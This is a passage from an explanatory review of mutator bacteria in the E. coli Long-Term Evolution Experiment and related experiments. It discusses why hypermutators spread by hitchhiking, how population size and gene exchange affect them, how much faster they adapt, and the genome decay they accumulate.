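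Shaver, Dombrowski and colleagues (2002), in *Fitness evolution and the rise of mutator alleles in experimental Escherichia coli populations*, tracked the takeovers in the first three hypermutable populations. Each took more than 1,000 generations, which is much too fast for drift but slow for a single strong sweep. In two populations, fitness rose substantially as the mutators spread. In the third, the population gained little overall, but the mutators became fitter as they neared fixation. These fitness gains are what hitchhiking would produce. They also found that normal cells were acquiring beneficial mutations at the same time, which slowed at least one of the takeovers through clonal interference.

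Mutators can also take over in stages. In Tanaka, Bergstrom and Levin's model (*Evolution of Mutator Genes in Bacterial Populations*), mutators that acquire a beneficial mutation early enough end a sweep at a higher frequency than they started with, and so have a better chance in the next one. *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* notes that researchers disagree about whether mutators usually rise over several sweeps or go from rare to fixed in one.

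Direct selection would require the broken gene itself to speed up growth, perhaps by saving the energy used for repair. When Galeota-Sprung deleted *mutS* from *E. coli*, the deletion had no detectable effect on growth. Deleting *mutL* slowed growth by about 9% in one of the two strains tested, yet the *mutL* mutators still took over most populations of that strain. The winning mutators were significantly fitter than the original ones, so they had gained beneficial mutations during the experiment. Raynes and colleagues saw the same in yeast with two copies of each chromosome. Mutators and normal cells started out about equally fit, but mutators isolated 180 generations later had a 9% fitness advantage over normal cells.

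### Gene exchange

If mutators spread by hitchhiking, anything that separates a mutator gene from the beneficial mutations it produced should slow their spread. Galeota-Sprung tested this with two versions of *E. coli* that could pass DNA between cells by conjugation, which requires direct contact. A difference in two genes made exchange about 100 times as frequent in one version as in the other. The cultures were diluted 1 in 100 every day, as in the LTEE.

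With little exchange, *mutL* mutators that started at 50% took over all five populations within about 80 generations. Starting at 5%, they took over four of the five. With frequent exchange, they took over only three of the five populations from 50%, even though the experiment ran for another 500 generations, and two of the five from 5%. In the populations where the mutators did not take over, normal cells had become much fitter than their ancestor, possibly by acquiring beneficial mutations from mutators.

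According to Galeota-Sprung's simulations, exchange slowed the mutators mainly by giving some of them a working copy of *mutL*, so that they stopped being mutators. If so, exchange should matter less for a repair gene far from the points where transfer starts, because cells usually break contact before much DNA has passed. When the experiment was repeated with *mutS*, which lies far from those points, exchange had almost no effect.

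Sexual reproduction in yeast seems to have a stronger effect, but the evidence is less clear. Raynes and colleagues started each population with about half mutators and let it grow for 150 generations. Mutators increased in all ten asexual populations with two copies of each chromosome and approached fixation in seven. They declined towards extinction in every sexual population, but they also declined in ten asexual populations with one copy of each chromosome. The sexual populations passed through a one-copy stage, so the immediate harm from severe mutations may have been enough to eliminate the mutators without gene exchange. The LTEE's bacteria have one chromosome and no gene exchange, yet mutators still spread in them. Either severe mutations are rarer there than in this yeast, or the available mutations were beneficial enough to make up for them.

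### Why population size matters

A mutator's cost and its possible reward depend on population size in different ways. The cost applies to each offspring regardless of how many other cells there are, but a successful sweep is worth more in a larger population because the winner's descendants replace everyone. Wylie and colleagues therefore compared the expected number of descendants that a mutator gains and loses. By their estimate, selection favours mutators when

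*N* × *π* × *U*_b > *U*_d

where *N* is the population size, *U*_b and *U*_d are the rates of beneficial and harmful mutations, and *π* is the chance that a new beneficial mutation survives and takes over. Most do not, because a mutation that exists in only a few cells can easily disappear by accident.

"Favours" here means only that a mutator does better than a neutral mutation would, though it still usually dies out. If harmful mutations are 100 times as common as beneficial ones and the beneficial ones increase fitness by 10%, *π* is about 18%, and selection favours mutators in populations above roughly 550 cells. An LTEE population has about 5 million cells at its smallest. By the same rule, selection would still favour mutators at that size if beneficial mutations of that strength were several hundred thousand times rarer than harmful ones.

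Raynes, Wylie and colleagues (2018), in *Sign of selection on mutation rate modifiers depends on population size*, tested the prediction in yeast. They mixed normal yeast in roughly equal numbers with a strain whose mutation rate was about 20 times normal because it lacked a mismatch repair gene. They then varied how many cells survived each transfer. They predicted from simulations that the advantage would reverse between about 50 and 1,000 surviving cells. The table gives the results after 225 to 250 generations.

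| Cells surviving each transfer | Competitions | Mutators won | Mutators lost | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 276 | 162 | 25 | 89 |
| About 80 | 275 | 112 | 124 | 39 |
| About 20 | 273 | 53 | 208 | 12 |

A neutral strain would have won about half of the decided competitions at every population size. The mutators won roughly half at 80 cells, but at 20 cells they lost about four times as often as they won. The direction of selection changed with population size, whereas selection usually only weakens in small populations, because chance outweighs small differences in growth.

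In the large populations, all the winning mutators that Raynes and colleagues tested were fitter than their ancestors, as hitchhiking requires. In the small populations, some were no fitter or less fit, so they had probably won by chance. The normal cells that won in small populations had gained little or no fitness and had mostly outlasted competitors that were accumulating harmful mutations.

The population size above which selection favours mutators depends on more than these simple rates. *Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* (2018) concludes from a mathematical model that clonal interference strongly affects this threshold. Burch, Raynes and Weinreich (2021), in *When good mutations go bad*, point out that selection reverses in a similar way for other inherited traits, including some that change how often cells exchange genes.

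Raynes and colleagues think that population size may help explain why mutators appear often in laboratory experiments but only sporadically in nature. Wild bacteria are numerous, but many live in small, separate groups or pass through bottlenecks when a few cells infect a new host. A mutator in such a group suffers the full effect of its harmful mutations and has few chances to acquire a beneficial one before it dies out.

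## Did the hypermutable populations adapt faster?

The hypermutable populations adapted faster, but the gain was small compared with the hundredfold rise in their mutation rate. They became at most about 10% fitter than the other populations.

After hypermutability spreads through a population by hitchhiking, adaptation could speed up or slow down, because both beneficial and harmful mutations become more common.

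### The early hypermutators

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski predicted in a 2013 paper, reprinted in Wiser's *An Analysis of Fitness in Long-Term Asexual Evolution Experiments* (2015), that hypermutators would follow the same kind of fitness curve as other populations, but faster. In their model, fitness follows the power law *w* = (*bt* + 1)^*a*. The exponent *a* depends only on how quickly the benefits of new mutations shrink as the bacteria become fitter. The factor *b* sets the pace and depends partly on how often beneficial mutations arise.

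The researchers pooled the three populations that became hypermutable early (Ara−2, Ara+3 and Ara−4) and compared them with the six that kept the ancestral mutation rate. The hypermutable group had higher average fitness at 28 of 31 time points between generations 5,000 and 50,000. The model reproduced this gap when only its rate of beneficial mutations changed, rising a hundredfold at generation 4,667, the average time at which the three populations became hypermutable.

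This result is better evidence for the direction of the predicted effect than for its size. The ancestor's beneficial mutation rate was unknown, so the researchers used the value that best fitted the gap, 1.7 per million cells per generation (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 61). Wiser regards this estimate as a lower bound. The model also left out harmful mutations, because they were expected to reduce fitness by much less than the bacteria had gained.

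### Competitions at generations 40,000 to 60,000

Lenski and colleagues later measured the gap more precisely. Three of their nine populations, Ara−4, Ara+3 and Ara−1, were hypermutators, though Ara−1 became one only after generation 26,000. Each population competed for three days against a strain taken from Ara−5 at generation 40,000 instead of against the ancestor. Twenty researchers each ran one round of 27 competitions and Wiser ran another 22 rounds, which gave about 40 measurements per population at each time point.

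The three hypermutators were the three fittest populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. If mutation rate made no difference, the chance of this at any one time point would be 3/9 × 2/8 × 1/7, or 1 in 84. Multiplying the probabilities for the three time points would overstate the evidence, because a population that is ahead at generation 40,000 is usually still ahead at 60,000.

The hypermutators also accounted for much of the difference in mean fitness between populations. The table gives the standard deviation among populations after Lenski and colleagues removed the part due to measurement error.

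| Populations included | Generation 40,000 | Generation 50,000 | Generation 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4.42% | 4.48% | 5.11% |
| Without the three hypermutators | 2.95% | 2.63% | 3.82% |
| Also without Ara+1 | 1.85% | 1.45% | 1.35% |

These figures limit how far ahead the hypermutators can have been. If *V*₉, *V*₆ and *V*₃ are the variances (squared standard deviations) among all nine populations, the six ordinary ones and the three hypermutators, and *d* is the gap between the averages of the two groups, then

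8*V*₉ = 5*V*₆ + 2*V*₃ + 2*d*²

The gap *d* is largest if the three hypermutators were equally fit, so that *V*₃ is zero. It is then between 7.5% and 8.3%, depending on the generation.

Most of this lead already existed at generation 40,000. Over the next 20,000 generations, the hypermutators' fitness rose by just under 6% on average, compared with 4.7% for the other six populations, or 5.2% without Ara+1, which barely improved. An ordinary population can also start adapting faster without any change in mutation rate. Ara+4 gained 5.2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000, more than any other population, so Lenski and colleagues checked whether it had become a hypermutator. Fluctuation tests on three strains from generation 60,000 showed no sign that it had.

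### Why a hundredfold higher rate gave so little

In the six populations with the ancestral mutation rate, the exponent *a* is about 1/12. A population that adapts *k* times as fast along such a curve eventually has *k*^(1/12) times the fitness of the others. If a hundredfold higher mutation rate had made adaptation 100 times as fast, the hypermutators would have become about 47% fitter than the ordinary populations. A lead of 8% corresponds to adapting only about 2.5 times as fast. Even so, an ordinary population would need about 125,000 generations to become as fit as such a hypermutator is at generation 50,000.

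Ordinary populations already had plenty of beneficial mutations. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski estimated the effective size of an LTEE population at about 33 million cells, after allowing for the daily transfers. At 1.7 beneficial mutations per million cells, an ordinary population produces about 56 new ones per generation, while a hypermutable population produces about 5,600. Chance and clonal interference eliminate most of them, which limits how fast a large asexual population can adapt.

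The advantage of a high mutation rate also shrinks as the bacteria improve. Couce et al. (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the effects of mutations across the genome in LTEE strains. The overall distribution of effects stayed much the same, but its beneficial end declined. Chihoub, Pintard and colleagues (2025) studied mutations in the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and found that the fitness effects of both beneficial and harmful ones shrank over 15,000 generations.

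The long-run genetic load does not depend on how severe each harmful mutation is, so the benefit of hypermutability should shrink faster than its harm.

Jagdish (2023) found in a doctoral thesis that fitness kept rising in a population that had already adapted for more than 30,000 generations. The increases coincided with the fixation of beneficial mutations, although fixations had become much rarer.

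### Limits of the comparison

Half of the hypermutable populations are missing from the 2015 competitions. According to Wiser, usable fitness data end at generation 4,000 for Ara+6, 30,000 for Ara−2 and 32,000 for Ara−3. The data for Ara+6 and Ara−3 end before they became hypermutable.

Ara−2 contributed to the 2013 comparison, but it may have benefited less from its extra mutations than the other hypermutable populations did. In a preprint, Ascensao, Yu and Hallatschek (2026) compared the role of chance in Ara−2 and Ara+2. After about 2,000 generations, the random fluctuations in Ara−2 became 1.5 to 5 times as strong as the daily transfers alone would produce. A beneficial mutation is therefore only about half as likely to establish itself in Ara−2 as in Ara+2. The fluctuations grew stronger at about the time Ara−2 became hypermutable, which may be a coincidence.

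Faster adaptation could also lead to hypermutability, because a population that adapts faster for other reasons has more selective sweeps and so is more likely to become hypermutable. This effect is probably weak. At the 5% chance per sweep in Lenski's post for The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, going from 14 sweeps to 17 raises the chance of becoming hypermutable only from 51% to 58%. Such a small difference probably doesn't fully explain why all three hypermutators ranked highest.

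The choice of opponent could matter too. Fitness measured against one strain predicts the outcome against another only if fitness is transitive, meaning that a strain that beats B also beats everything B beats. In a preprint, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026) tested beneficial mutations from early in the LTEE. In about 80% of the strain pairs, a mutation's advantage depended on how common it was, and several combinations of strains were not transitive.

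Across the populations overall, the results do not seem to depend much on the competitor strain. Lenski and colleagues used the 2013 competitions against the ancestor to predict each population's fitness at generation 60,000. The predictions correlated well with their own measurements against the Ara−5 strain (*r* = 0.82). Four populations were fitter than predicted and five were less fit.

### Ara+1 and its mobile DNA

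A higher mutation rate does not always lead to higher fitness. Ara+1 kept its ordinary point mutation rate but acquired an unusual number of mutations caused by the insertion sequence IS*150*. Insertion sequences are pieces of DNA, about 700 to 2,500 base pairs long, that can copy themselves to new places in the genome and often disable the gene where they land. The ancestor has five copies of IS*150*, and by generation 50,000 the sequenced cells of Ara+1 had 40.

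Ara+1 was the least fit of the nine populations at all three time points, at least 4% below the next. It should have had the most room for improvement, but it gained only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, half the average gain. Lenski and colleagues suggested that the insertions had left it with fewer ways to improve, but stressed that this was conjecture.

Consuegra, Gaffé and colleagues (2021), in *Insertion-sequence-mediated mutations both promote and constrain evolvability during a long-term experiment*, found that the insertions had helped at first. A strain from generation 2,000 was about 24% fitter than the ancestor, and three IS*150* mutations accounted for more than half of this gain. One deleted genes for using the sugar ribose (an advantage of 1–2%), another reduced the activity of a gene involved in building the cell wall (5–6%), and the third disabled a gene called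 *nadR* (about 8%).

Two of the three mutations added new copies of IS*150*, and each copy carries the gene for the enzyme that moves the element. Consuegra and colleagues think this created a feedback loop in which more copies led to more copying. They looked for a mutation that made IS*150* itself more active but found none. Between generations 1,500 and 5,000, mutations involving IS*150* accumulated at about 3.3 per 1,000 generations, compared with 0.45 after generation 10,000.

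Consuegra and colleagues used a hypothetical gene to show how such insertions might block later progress. Losing the gene's function completely increases fitness by 5%, while halving its activity increases it by 10%. An insertion easily causes the complete loss, but later mutations can hardly restore half the activity of a gene interrupted by a thousand extra base pairs. A point mutation might halve the activity directly, and if it reduces the activity too much, another point mutation can adjust it.

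Extra copies also make it more likely that two copies of the same element will recombine, which deletes or rearranges the DNA between them. Five copies form 10 possible pairs, and 40 copies form 780.

The pattern extends beyond Ara+1. Across the nine populations, those with more insertion-related mutations had lower fitness at generation 50,000 (*r* = −0.91). During the first 4,000 generations, however, populations with more of these mutations were fitter. Over the whole period, each extra copy was associated with a fitness loss of 0.6% to 0.8%, which Consuegra and colleagues found surprisingly large. These are correlations, and Ara+1 strongly influences the fitted line because it has far more insertions than any other population.

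The insertions may also explain part of the hypermutators' success. Consuegra and colleagues estimated that hypermutability increased fitness by about 8–10%, but this estimate fell by half or more when they accounted for the number of insertion-related mutations. Lineages fixed such mutations about half as often while they were hypermutable (48 in 215,500 generations) as they did at the ordinary mutation rate (185 in 384,500 generations).

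A likely reason is that some insertions occur much more often than any particular point mutation. In an ordinary population, a beneficial insertion can therefore spread before a point mutation with a similar effect appears. In a hypermutable population, the point mutation is more likely to appear in time to compete. If this explanation is correct, the hypermutators gained partly by producing more beneficial point mutations, and partly because those mutations outcompeted insertions that would have been hard to improve on later.

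## When does a higher mutation rate speed adaptation in other experiments?

In other experiments, a higher mutation rate sped up adaptation mainly where beneficial mutations were so scarce that the population had to wait for them. It made little difference where they were already plentiful. At the highest rates, adaptation sometimes slowed or reversed.

### Why asexual populations have a speed limit

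The benefit of a higher mutation rate depends on the mutation supply, which is the mutation rate multiplied by the population size. If the supply is small, each beneficial mutation spreads through the population well before the next one appears. Doubling the mutation rate halves the wait between them, so the population adapts almost twice as fast.

If the supply of beneficial mutations is large, many spread at once in separate lineages, and most disappear when one lineage takes over. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* notes that researchers can observe this clonal interference directly by sequencing a whole population at several time points. Most of a hypermutator's extra beneficial mutations are lost this way, but adaptation still speeds up a little because the lineage that takes over is the best of a larger number of competitors.

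A rough calculation shows when interference begins. In a population of *N* cells, *NU*_b beneficial mutations arise per generation. If each speeds up growth by a fraction *s*, about 2*s* of them survive the first few generations . A sweep takes about ln(*Ns*)/*s* generations. The number of rivals that become established during one sweep is therefore

*A* = *NU*_b × 2*s* × ln(*Ns*)/*s* = 2*NU*_b ln(*Ns*)

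If *A* is far below 1, sweeps rarely overlap. For the LTEE, *A* is about 1,700 if the average benefit is 10%, based on estimates by Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (33 million cells and 1.7 beneficial mutations per million).

*Interference effects of deleterious and beneficial mutations in large asexual populations* gives formulas for the speed of adaptation in both situations. Without interference, fitness rises by about 4*NU*_b*s*² per generation, so it is proportional to the mutation rate. With strong interference, the speed is approximately

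*R* = *s*² (ln *A*)² / ln(*Ns*)

The mutation rate appears only inside a logarithm in this formula. If it rises a hundredfold in the LTEE, *A* goes from 1,700 to 170,000, but *R* increases only about 2.6 times, close to the factor of about 2.5 implied by the hypermutators' lead in fitness. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula leaves out lineages that acquire a second beneficial mutation while the first is still spreading, which must happen often with so many mutations available.

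As the mutation rate rises, harmful mutations eventually slow adaptation. If each one does only slight damage, a beneficial mutation cannot spread once its carriers acquire harmful mutations at a rate higher than its benefit. According to the same theory, small populations adapt fastest when the rate of harmful mutations is about 2.27 times the average benefit. With an average benefit of 10%, that is 0.23 harmful mutations per genome per generation, more than 20 times the rate Lenski assumes for the LTEE's hypermutators.

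*Optimizing Evolution Under Cyclic Selection* (2026) explains the peak with a model of B cells, the immune cells that produce antibodies. The next improvement usually arises in the fittest group of cells. At a low mutation rate, this group grows quickly but rarely produces a beneficial mutation. At a very high rate, harmful mutations keep the group so small that it also produces few beneficial ones, even though each cell mutates often.

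### Diminishing returns in *E. coli*

De Visser, Zeyl and colleagues (1999) tested the speed limit on adaptation in *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations*. They let 48 populations of *E. coli* evolve for 1,000 generations in the glucose medium used in the LTEE. The founding strains had mutation rates of 1, 3.3 or about 35 times normal, and were either new to the medium or already adapted to it. The researchers kept each population at one of two sizes, with four populations for each combination of mutation rate, prior adaptation and size.

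Fitness gains rose in proportion to mutation supply only in the well-adapted strains. In the unadapted strains, they levelled off as supply increased. This is probably because many different mutations can improve a poorly adapted cell, so even a normal mutation rate produces several at once. Fewer mutations can improve a well-adapted cell, so its population spends more time waiting for one.

A thousand generations is only five months of daily transfers in the LTEE, which leaves little time for mildly harmful mutations to accumulate. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about the flattening of the curve than about its eventual decline.

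### When the fastest mutators fell behind

The decline appeared in a longer experiment with a higher maximum mutation rate. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) built four strains with mutation rates of 1, 16, 22 and 139 times normal. Eight populations of each strain evolved for about 3,000 generations in a minimal medium. Only 1 part in 100,000 of each culture was transferred each day, so the effective population sizes were between 42,500 and 92,800 cells, far smaller than in the LTEE.

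The table shows the average increase in maximum growth rate over the ancestor, along with two measures from generation 3,000. Common mutations are those that more than half of a population carried.

| Starting mutation rate | Gain by generation 1,000 | Gain by generation 3,000 | Common mutations per population | Final mutation rate, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.01 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 206% |
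| 16 times normal | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 49% |
| 22 times normal | 0.40 | 1.1 | 12 | 87% |
| 139 times normal | 0.57 | 0.6 | 68 | 18% |

The fastest mutators had the highest average fitness at generation 1,000 and the lowest at generation 3,000. Their final average was slightly below the normal strain's, but each figure had a standard error of 0.2, so the two are indistinguishable. Individual populations give better evidence of harm, because several populations of the fastest mutators gained fitness and then lost it, ending near their starting point.

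The gains of the other strains are also hard to interpret. The strain with 22 times the normal mutation rate began with a much lower growth rate than the others, so it had more room to improve. The populations with normal mutation rates barely improved for 1,000 generations, although the researchers expected a beneficial mutation to establish itself within 44 generations even in the slowest population. A shortage of mutations therefore does not fully explain the delay.

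Ordinary genetic load does not explain the decline of the fastest mutators either. Their mutation rate was about 0.036 point mutations per genome per generation, slightly lower than that of a typical LTEE hypermutator. Sprouffske and colleagues compared their results with several mathematical models, none of which predicted such a large loss of fitness at this rate.

A mutation rate much higher than the estimate probably doesn't explain this result. The strain had changes in both *mutL* and *dnaQ*, the gene for the proofreading part of DNA polymerase, and the researchers had expected it to mutate about 4,500 times as fast as normal. At that rate, about 1.5 mutations per genome per generation, each population would have had thousands of common mutations by generation 3,000. Sequencing found about 68, which fits the lower estimate.

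Alternatively, this strain may have been unusually fragile. Neither its ancestor nor two evolved populations grew in any of 96 stressful chemical environments, while the evolved populations of the other strains grew in 42 to 60 of them. The result suggests that very high mutation rates can be harmful, but the rate at which harm begins may depend on which genes are broken.

### Nine hundred days in a richer medium

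In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* (2021), Ho, Behringer and colleagues compared normal *E. coli* with mutators that lacked *mutL* and had about 140 times the normal rate of point mutations. The bacteria lived in tubes of rich broth, where different types can specialise on different foods or parts of the tube. Every day the researchers transferred 1/10, 1/10,000 or 1/10,000,000 of each culture to fresh broth. Smaller transfers need more doublings to regrow, so 900 days was about 3,000 generations at the largest transfer size and 21,000 at the smallest.

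| Share transferred each day | Fitness of mutators | Fitness of normal strain | Ratio of mutation rates at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 32 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 32 |
| 1/10,000,000 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 12 |

The fitness values are relative to each strain's own ancestor. None of the differences between mutators and normal populations was statistically significant, and tests after 90, 300 and 600 days also showed no advantage for mutators.

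However, these tests could easily have missed a small advantage. Ho and colleagues had fitness data for only 21 populations at day 900, or three or four per combination. At the largest transfer size, the mutators led by about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly the same size. The hypermutators in the LTEE led by at most about 10%. The experiment rules out an advantage proportional to the mutation rate, but it does not rule out a lead like the one in the LTEE.

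The mutation rates also moved closer together. In tests of resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin, the ancestral mutators had 250 times the normal mutation rate, but by day 900 the ratio was between 12 and 32. At the two smaller transfer sizes, this was mainly because the mutators' rates fell, and every mutator clone tested had a lower rate than its ancestor. The researchers had deleted *mutL*, so changes in other genes must have lowered the rates. At the largest transfer size, the ratio fell mostly because one normal population evolved a higher rate.

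Ho and colleagues suggest that this convergence in mutation rates helps explain why the mutators did not adapt faster. But they measured the rates only in the ancestors and at the end, so the rates may still have been far apart during the first 90 days. If they were, convergence can't be the whole explanation. The mutators still accumulated 4 to 23 times as many mutations per generation as the normal populations. Mutations that change proteins were about as likely to reach fixation as those that do not, which suggests that most of them spread by hitchhiking.

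### Adapting to antibiotics

Some of the clearest cases of mutators adapting faster involve antibiotics. *Acinetobacter baumannii Repeatedly Evolves a Hypermutator Phenotype in Response to Tigecycline* reports that this bacterium, which causes hospital infections, commonly evolved hypermutability under the antibiotic tigecycline. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports the same for *E. coli* under near-lethal ethanol.

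*Quantitative analysis of relationship between mutation rate and speed of adaptation* compared a normal strain of *E. coli* with 12 mutators, each made by deleting one or two of five genes for DNA repair and copying. The mutators had mutation rates from about 6 to 400 times normal. Four populations of each strain were exposed to each of five antibiotics, for 260 populations in all.

Each day, the researchers grew every population in a series of wells, each with twice the drug concentration of the one before. They started the next series with about 200,000 cells from the highest concentration that still allowed growth. After nine days, or about 70 generations, they calculated how many times per day the tolerated concentration had doubled.

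Resistance generally rose faster in strains with higher mutation rates. The exception was the strain with the highest rate, which lacked both *mutL* and *dnaQ* and acquired about one mutation per genome per generation. With chloramphenicol and trimethoprim, which mainly stop bacteria from growing, it adapted significantly more slowly than five strains with about a tenth of its mutation rate. With the other three drugs, which kill bacteria, the difference was not significant. With amikacin, one of these three, a higher mutation rate gave no clear advantage.

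A mathematical model of the experiment offers an explanation. It sets the death rate of cells with resistance *b* at

*γ* = *μ* (*x*/*b*)^*β* / ((*x*/*b*)^*β* + 1)

where *μ* is the growth rate, *x* is the logarithm of the drug concentration and *β* is how sharply the drug's effect increases. At *x* = *b*, cells die at half the rate at which they divide. If *x* doubles from there, their net growth falls to about 41% of *μ* when *β* is 0.5, but to only 6% when *β* is 4. With a gentle slope, less resistant cells keep dividing and can still produce the next useful mutation, so a higher mutation rate helps. With a steep slope, the few resistant cells have to multiply first, and mutating more often doesn't make that much faster.

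The fitted values of *β* were low for the two growth-stopping drugs and high for the three killing drugs, as this explanation requires. The model is less informative about why the fastest mutator did badly. That strain already grew slowly before the experiment, and the model assumes that growth slows as the mutation rate rises. The researchers acknowledge that losing the two genes together may be harmful for a reason other than the mutation rate, and that they have no data to tell the two explanations apart. The fastest mutator in the experiment of Sprouffske and colleagues had defects in the same two genes, so two of the best-known cases of a mutation rate that is too high may share this problem.

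### Evolutionary rescue

In a stable environment, a population that adapts slowly merely falls behind faster competitors. If the environment becomes lethal, the population dies out unless a mutant that can survive the new conditions arises in time. Biologists call survival through such adaptation evolutionary rescue.

Suppose a bacterial population has 100 million cell divisions left before it dies out, and only one particular point mutation can save it. In a normal strain, that mutation occurs about once in 10 billion divisions, so the chance of rescue is about 1%. In a hypermutator with 100 times the mutation rate, it occurs on average once in the 100 million divisions, so the chance is 63% (1 − e^−1). If the population needed two particular mutations in the same cell, the hypermutator's advantage would be closer to 10,000-fold.

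This advantage disappears if many different mutations would work. For example, knocking out any one of several genes might save a cell. If such a knockout happened once in a million divisions, the normal strain would already produce about 100 surviving mutants.

In *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*, Tuffaha and Wahl (2025) modelled a population of up to 10,000 cells in an environment that gradually becomes unlivable. About one mutation in 5,000 could save a cell. Mutators either arose during the decline or were present from the start. Higher mutation rates slowed growth, which stopped at one mutation per genome per generation.

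Allowing mutators to arise increased the chance of rescue by up to 40%. Strong mutators helped most when the normal mutation rate was low, because multiplying a low rate costs little. When the normal rate was already high, the same multiplication was harmful or fatal. If a share *α* of the population consists of mutators from the start, with *F* times the normal rate, the chance of rescue rises by a fraction of about

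(*F* − 1)*α*

When rescue is unlikely and mutations do little harm, the chance of rescue rises in proportion to the population's average mutation rate. If 5% of cells are mutators with 80 times the normal rate, rescue becomes almost five times as likely. Mutators with 100 times the normal rate that make up 0.05% of the cells, Lenski's illustrative figure for the LTEE, would make rescue only 5% more likely.

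In Tuffaha and Wahl's simulations, mutators never took over a population in a constant environment, because the model's only beneficial mutation is useless until the environment changes. The LTEE's environment is constant too, but its bacteria have many beneficial mutations available, so mutators can hitchhike with them without any threat of extinction.

### The conditions that decide the outcome

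Whether a higher mutation rate helps depends first on population size. With the LTEE's estimated rate of beneficial mutations and a benefit of 10%, *A* reaches 1 at about 36,000 cells. Well below this size, populations with a normal mutation rate often wait for beneficial mutations, so a higher rate can speed up adaptation almost in proportion. In very small populations, such as the yeast cultures with 20 survivors per transfer, harmful mutations outweigh this benefit. Far above this size, clonal interference wastes most of the extra mutations. The populations of Sprouffske and colleagues were near 36,000 cells, which may be why their faster mutators gained an early lead, although they used a different *E. coli* strain, which may have a different rate of beneficial mutations.

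A poorly adapted population has so many possible improvements that it hardly needs a higher mutation rate, as de Visser and colleagues found with their unadapted strains. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* reports that starting fitness explained almost all the inherited differences in how fast yeast strains with single deleted genes adapted to arsenite. Less fit strains adapted faster, and even strains missing genes that control the rate of new variation adapted at close to the speed their fitness predicted.

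A higher mutation rate can only do harm at the optimum, as Kessler and Levine argued. This is compatible with the results of de Visser and colleagues, whose well-adapted strains could still improve. A higher mutation rate should help most when improvements still exist but are hard to find.

The supply of beneficial mutations depends on the type of mutation as well as the rate. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes experiments by Agashe and colleagues with *E. coli* strains that made some types of mutation more often than normal. Strains that favoured types rare in the normal strain had access to more beneficial mutations, while strains that exaggerated the normal bias had up to ten times fewer. A hypermutator may therefore do well partly because its broken repair gene produces mutations that were rare in its ancestors.

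Longer experiments reveal more of the harm from a high mutation rate. A nine-day antibiotic experiment mostly measures how quickly bacteria evolve resistance, because it ends before most of the harm has built up. If the experiment by Sprouffske and colleagues had ended at generation 1,000, the fastest mutators would have looked clearly best adapted. The study of *Acinetobacter* describes hypermutators as "essentially a dead end" in the long run. That is too strong for large populations with room to improve, since the LTEE's hypermutators were still ahead in fitness after 60,000 generations.

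## What did the hypermutable populations lose?

The hypermutable populations lost about 1% of their growth rate to harmful mutations, and most of them also became worse at growing on foods other than glucose. The 1% loss stays about the same however long a population remains hypermutable, and it shrinks if the mutation rate falls. But selection does not remove mutations that are harmless in the flask, so these accumulate for as long as DNA repair is broken and remain after it recovers. Some of them damage genes that the cell would need in other environments.

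By a rough calculation, this damage builds up slowly. Suppose a cell needs ten genes of 1,000 base pairs each to feed on a certain sugar and uses them for nothing else. A hypermutator makes about one point mutation per 100 million base pairs per generation, so along one line of descent the ten genes would gain about 1.5 point mutations in 15,000 generations and 4.5 in 45,000. At the ancestral rate they would gain about 0.045 in 45,000 generations, so most ordinary populations would still have all ten genes unchanged.

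### Genomes that record mutation more than selection

*Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment* (Couce, Caudwell and colleagues, 2017) compared the LTEE's hypermutators with two other sets of *E. coli* genomes. One set came from mutation accumulation experiments, in which researchers repeatedly regrow a hypermutable strain from a single cell, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on. The other consisted of the LTEE's ancestor and a strain called ED1a, whose lineages separated in nature more than 20 million years ago.

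For each possible point mutation in the protein-coding genes, the researchers recorded whether it had occurred, then looked for the best predictors. The neighbouring DNA letters affect how often a mutation arises. Selection depends on factors such as whether the mutation changes a protein, how badly the change is likely to damage that protein, and whether the cell needs the gene. The table shows how much each kind of predictor contributed to the statistical model's explanatory power.

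| Genomes | Neighbouring letters | Effect on the protein | Importance and activity of the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strains separated in nature | 12% | 87% | 0.1% |
| Mutation accumulation experiments | 97.8% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| LTEE hypermutators | 97.3% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

In nature, a synonymous mutation was 16.6 times as likely to appear as one that changes a protein. In the LTEE's hypermutators, no factor related to selection made even a 1.5-fold difference. When Couce and colleagues looked only at the 544 genes that the bacteria need in the LTEE environment, the share attributed to effects on the protein rose to 13.6%, but neighbouring DNA letters still accounted for 85.6%.

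These percentages rank the predictors and do not measure how strong selection was. The model explained at most 0.25% of the variation in the LTEE data, because only a few thousand of several million possible mutations had occurred. Selection was clearly at work, since fitness kept rising, but it acted through a few dozen beneficial mutations per population among hundreds or thousands of others.

Selection could not act on those other mutations separately because the bacteria do not exchange genes. Suppose a population has one sweep every 1,000 generations. In that time a hypermutable lineage gains about 50 point mutations, and an ordinary one gains 0.5. If the winning lineage's beneficial mutation speeds up growth by 5% and one of its 50 passenger mutations slows it by 0.1%, the lineage still has an advantage of 4.9%, and the passenger becomes fixed, a process biologists call genetic draft.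 Selection needs about 1,000 generations to remove a mutation that slows growth by 0.1%, so the next sweep often comes first. In the LTEE, genetic draft left genomes that look much like those from single-cell bottlenecks, even though the populations are about 10 million times larger.

The decay is slow in absolute terms. At the fastest rates Couce and colleagues observed, a population without mismatch repair would lose a million base pairs in about 600,000 generations, or 250 years of daily transfers. Over 50,000 generations, it would lose roughly 83,000 base pairs, less than 2% of the genome.

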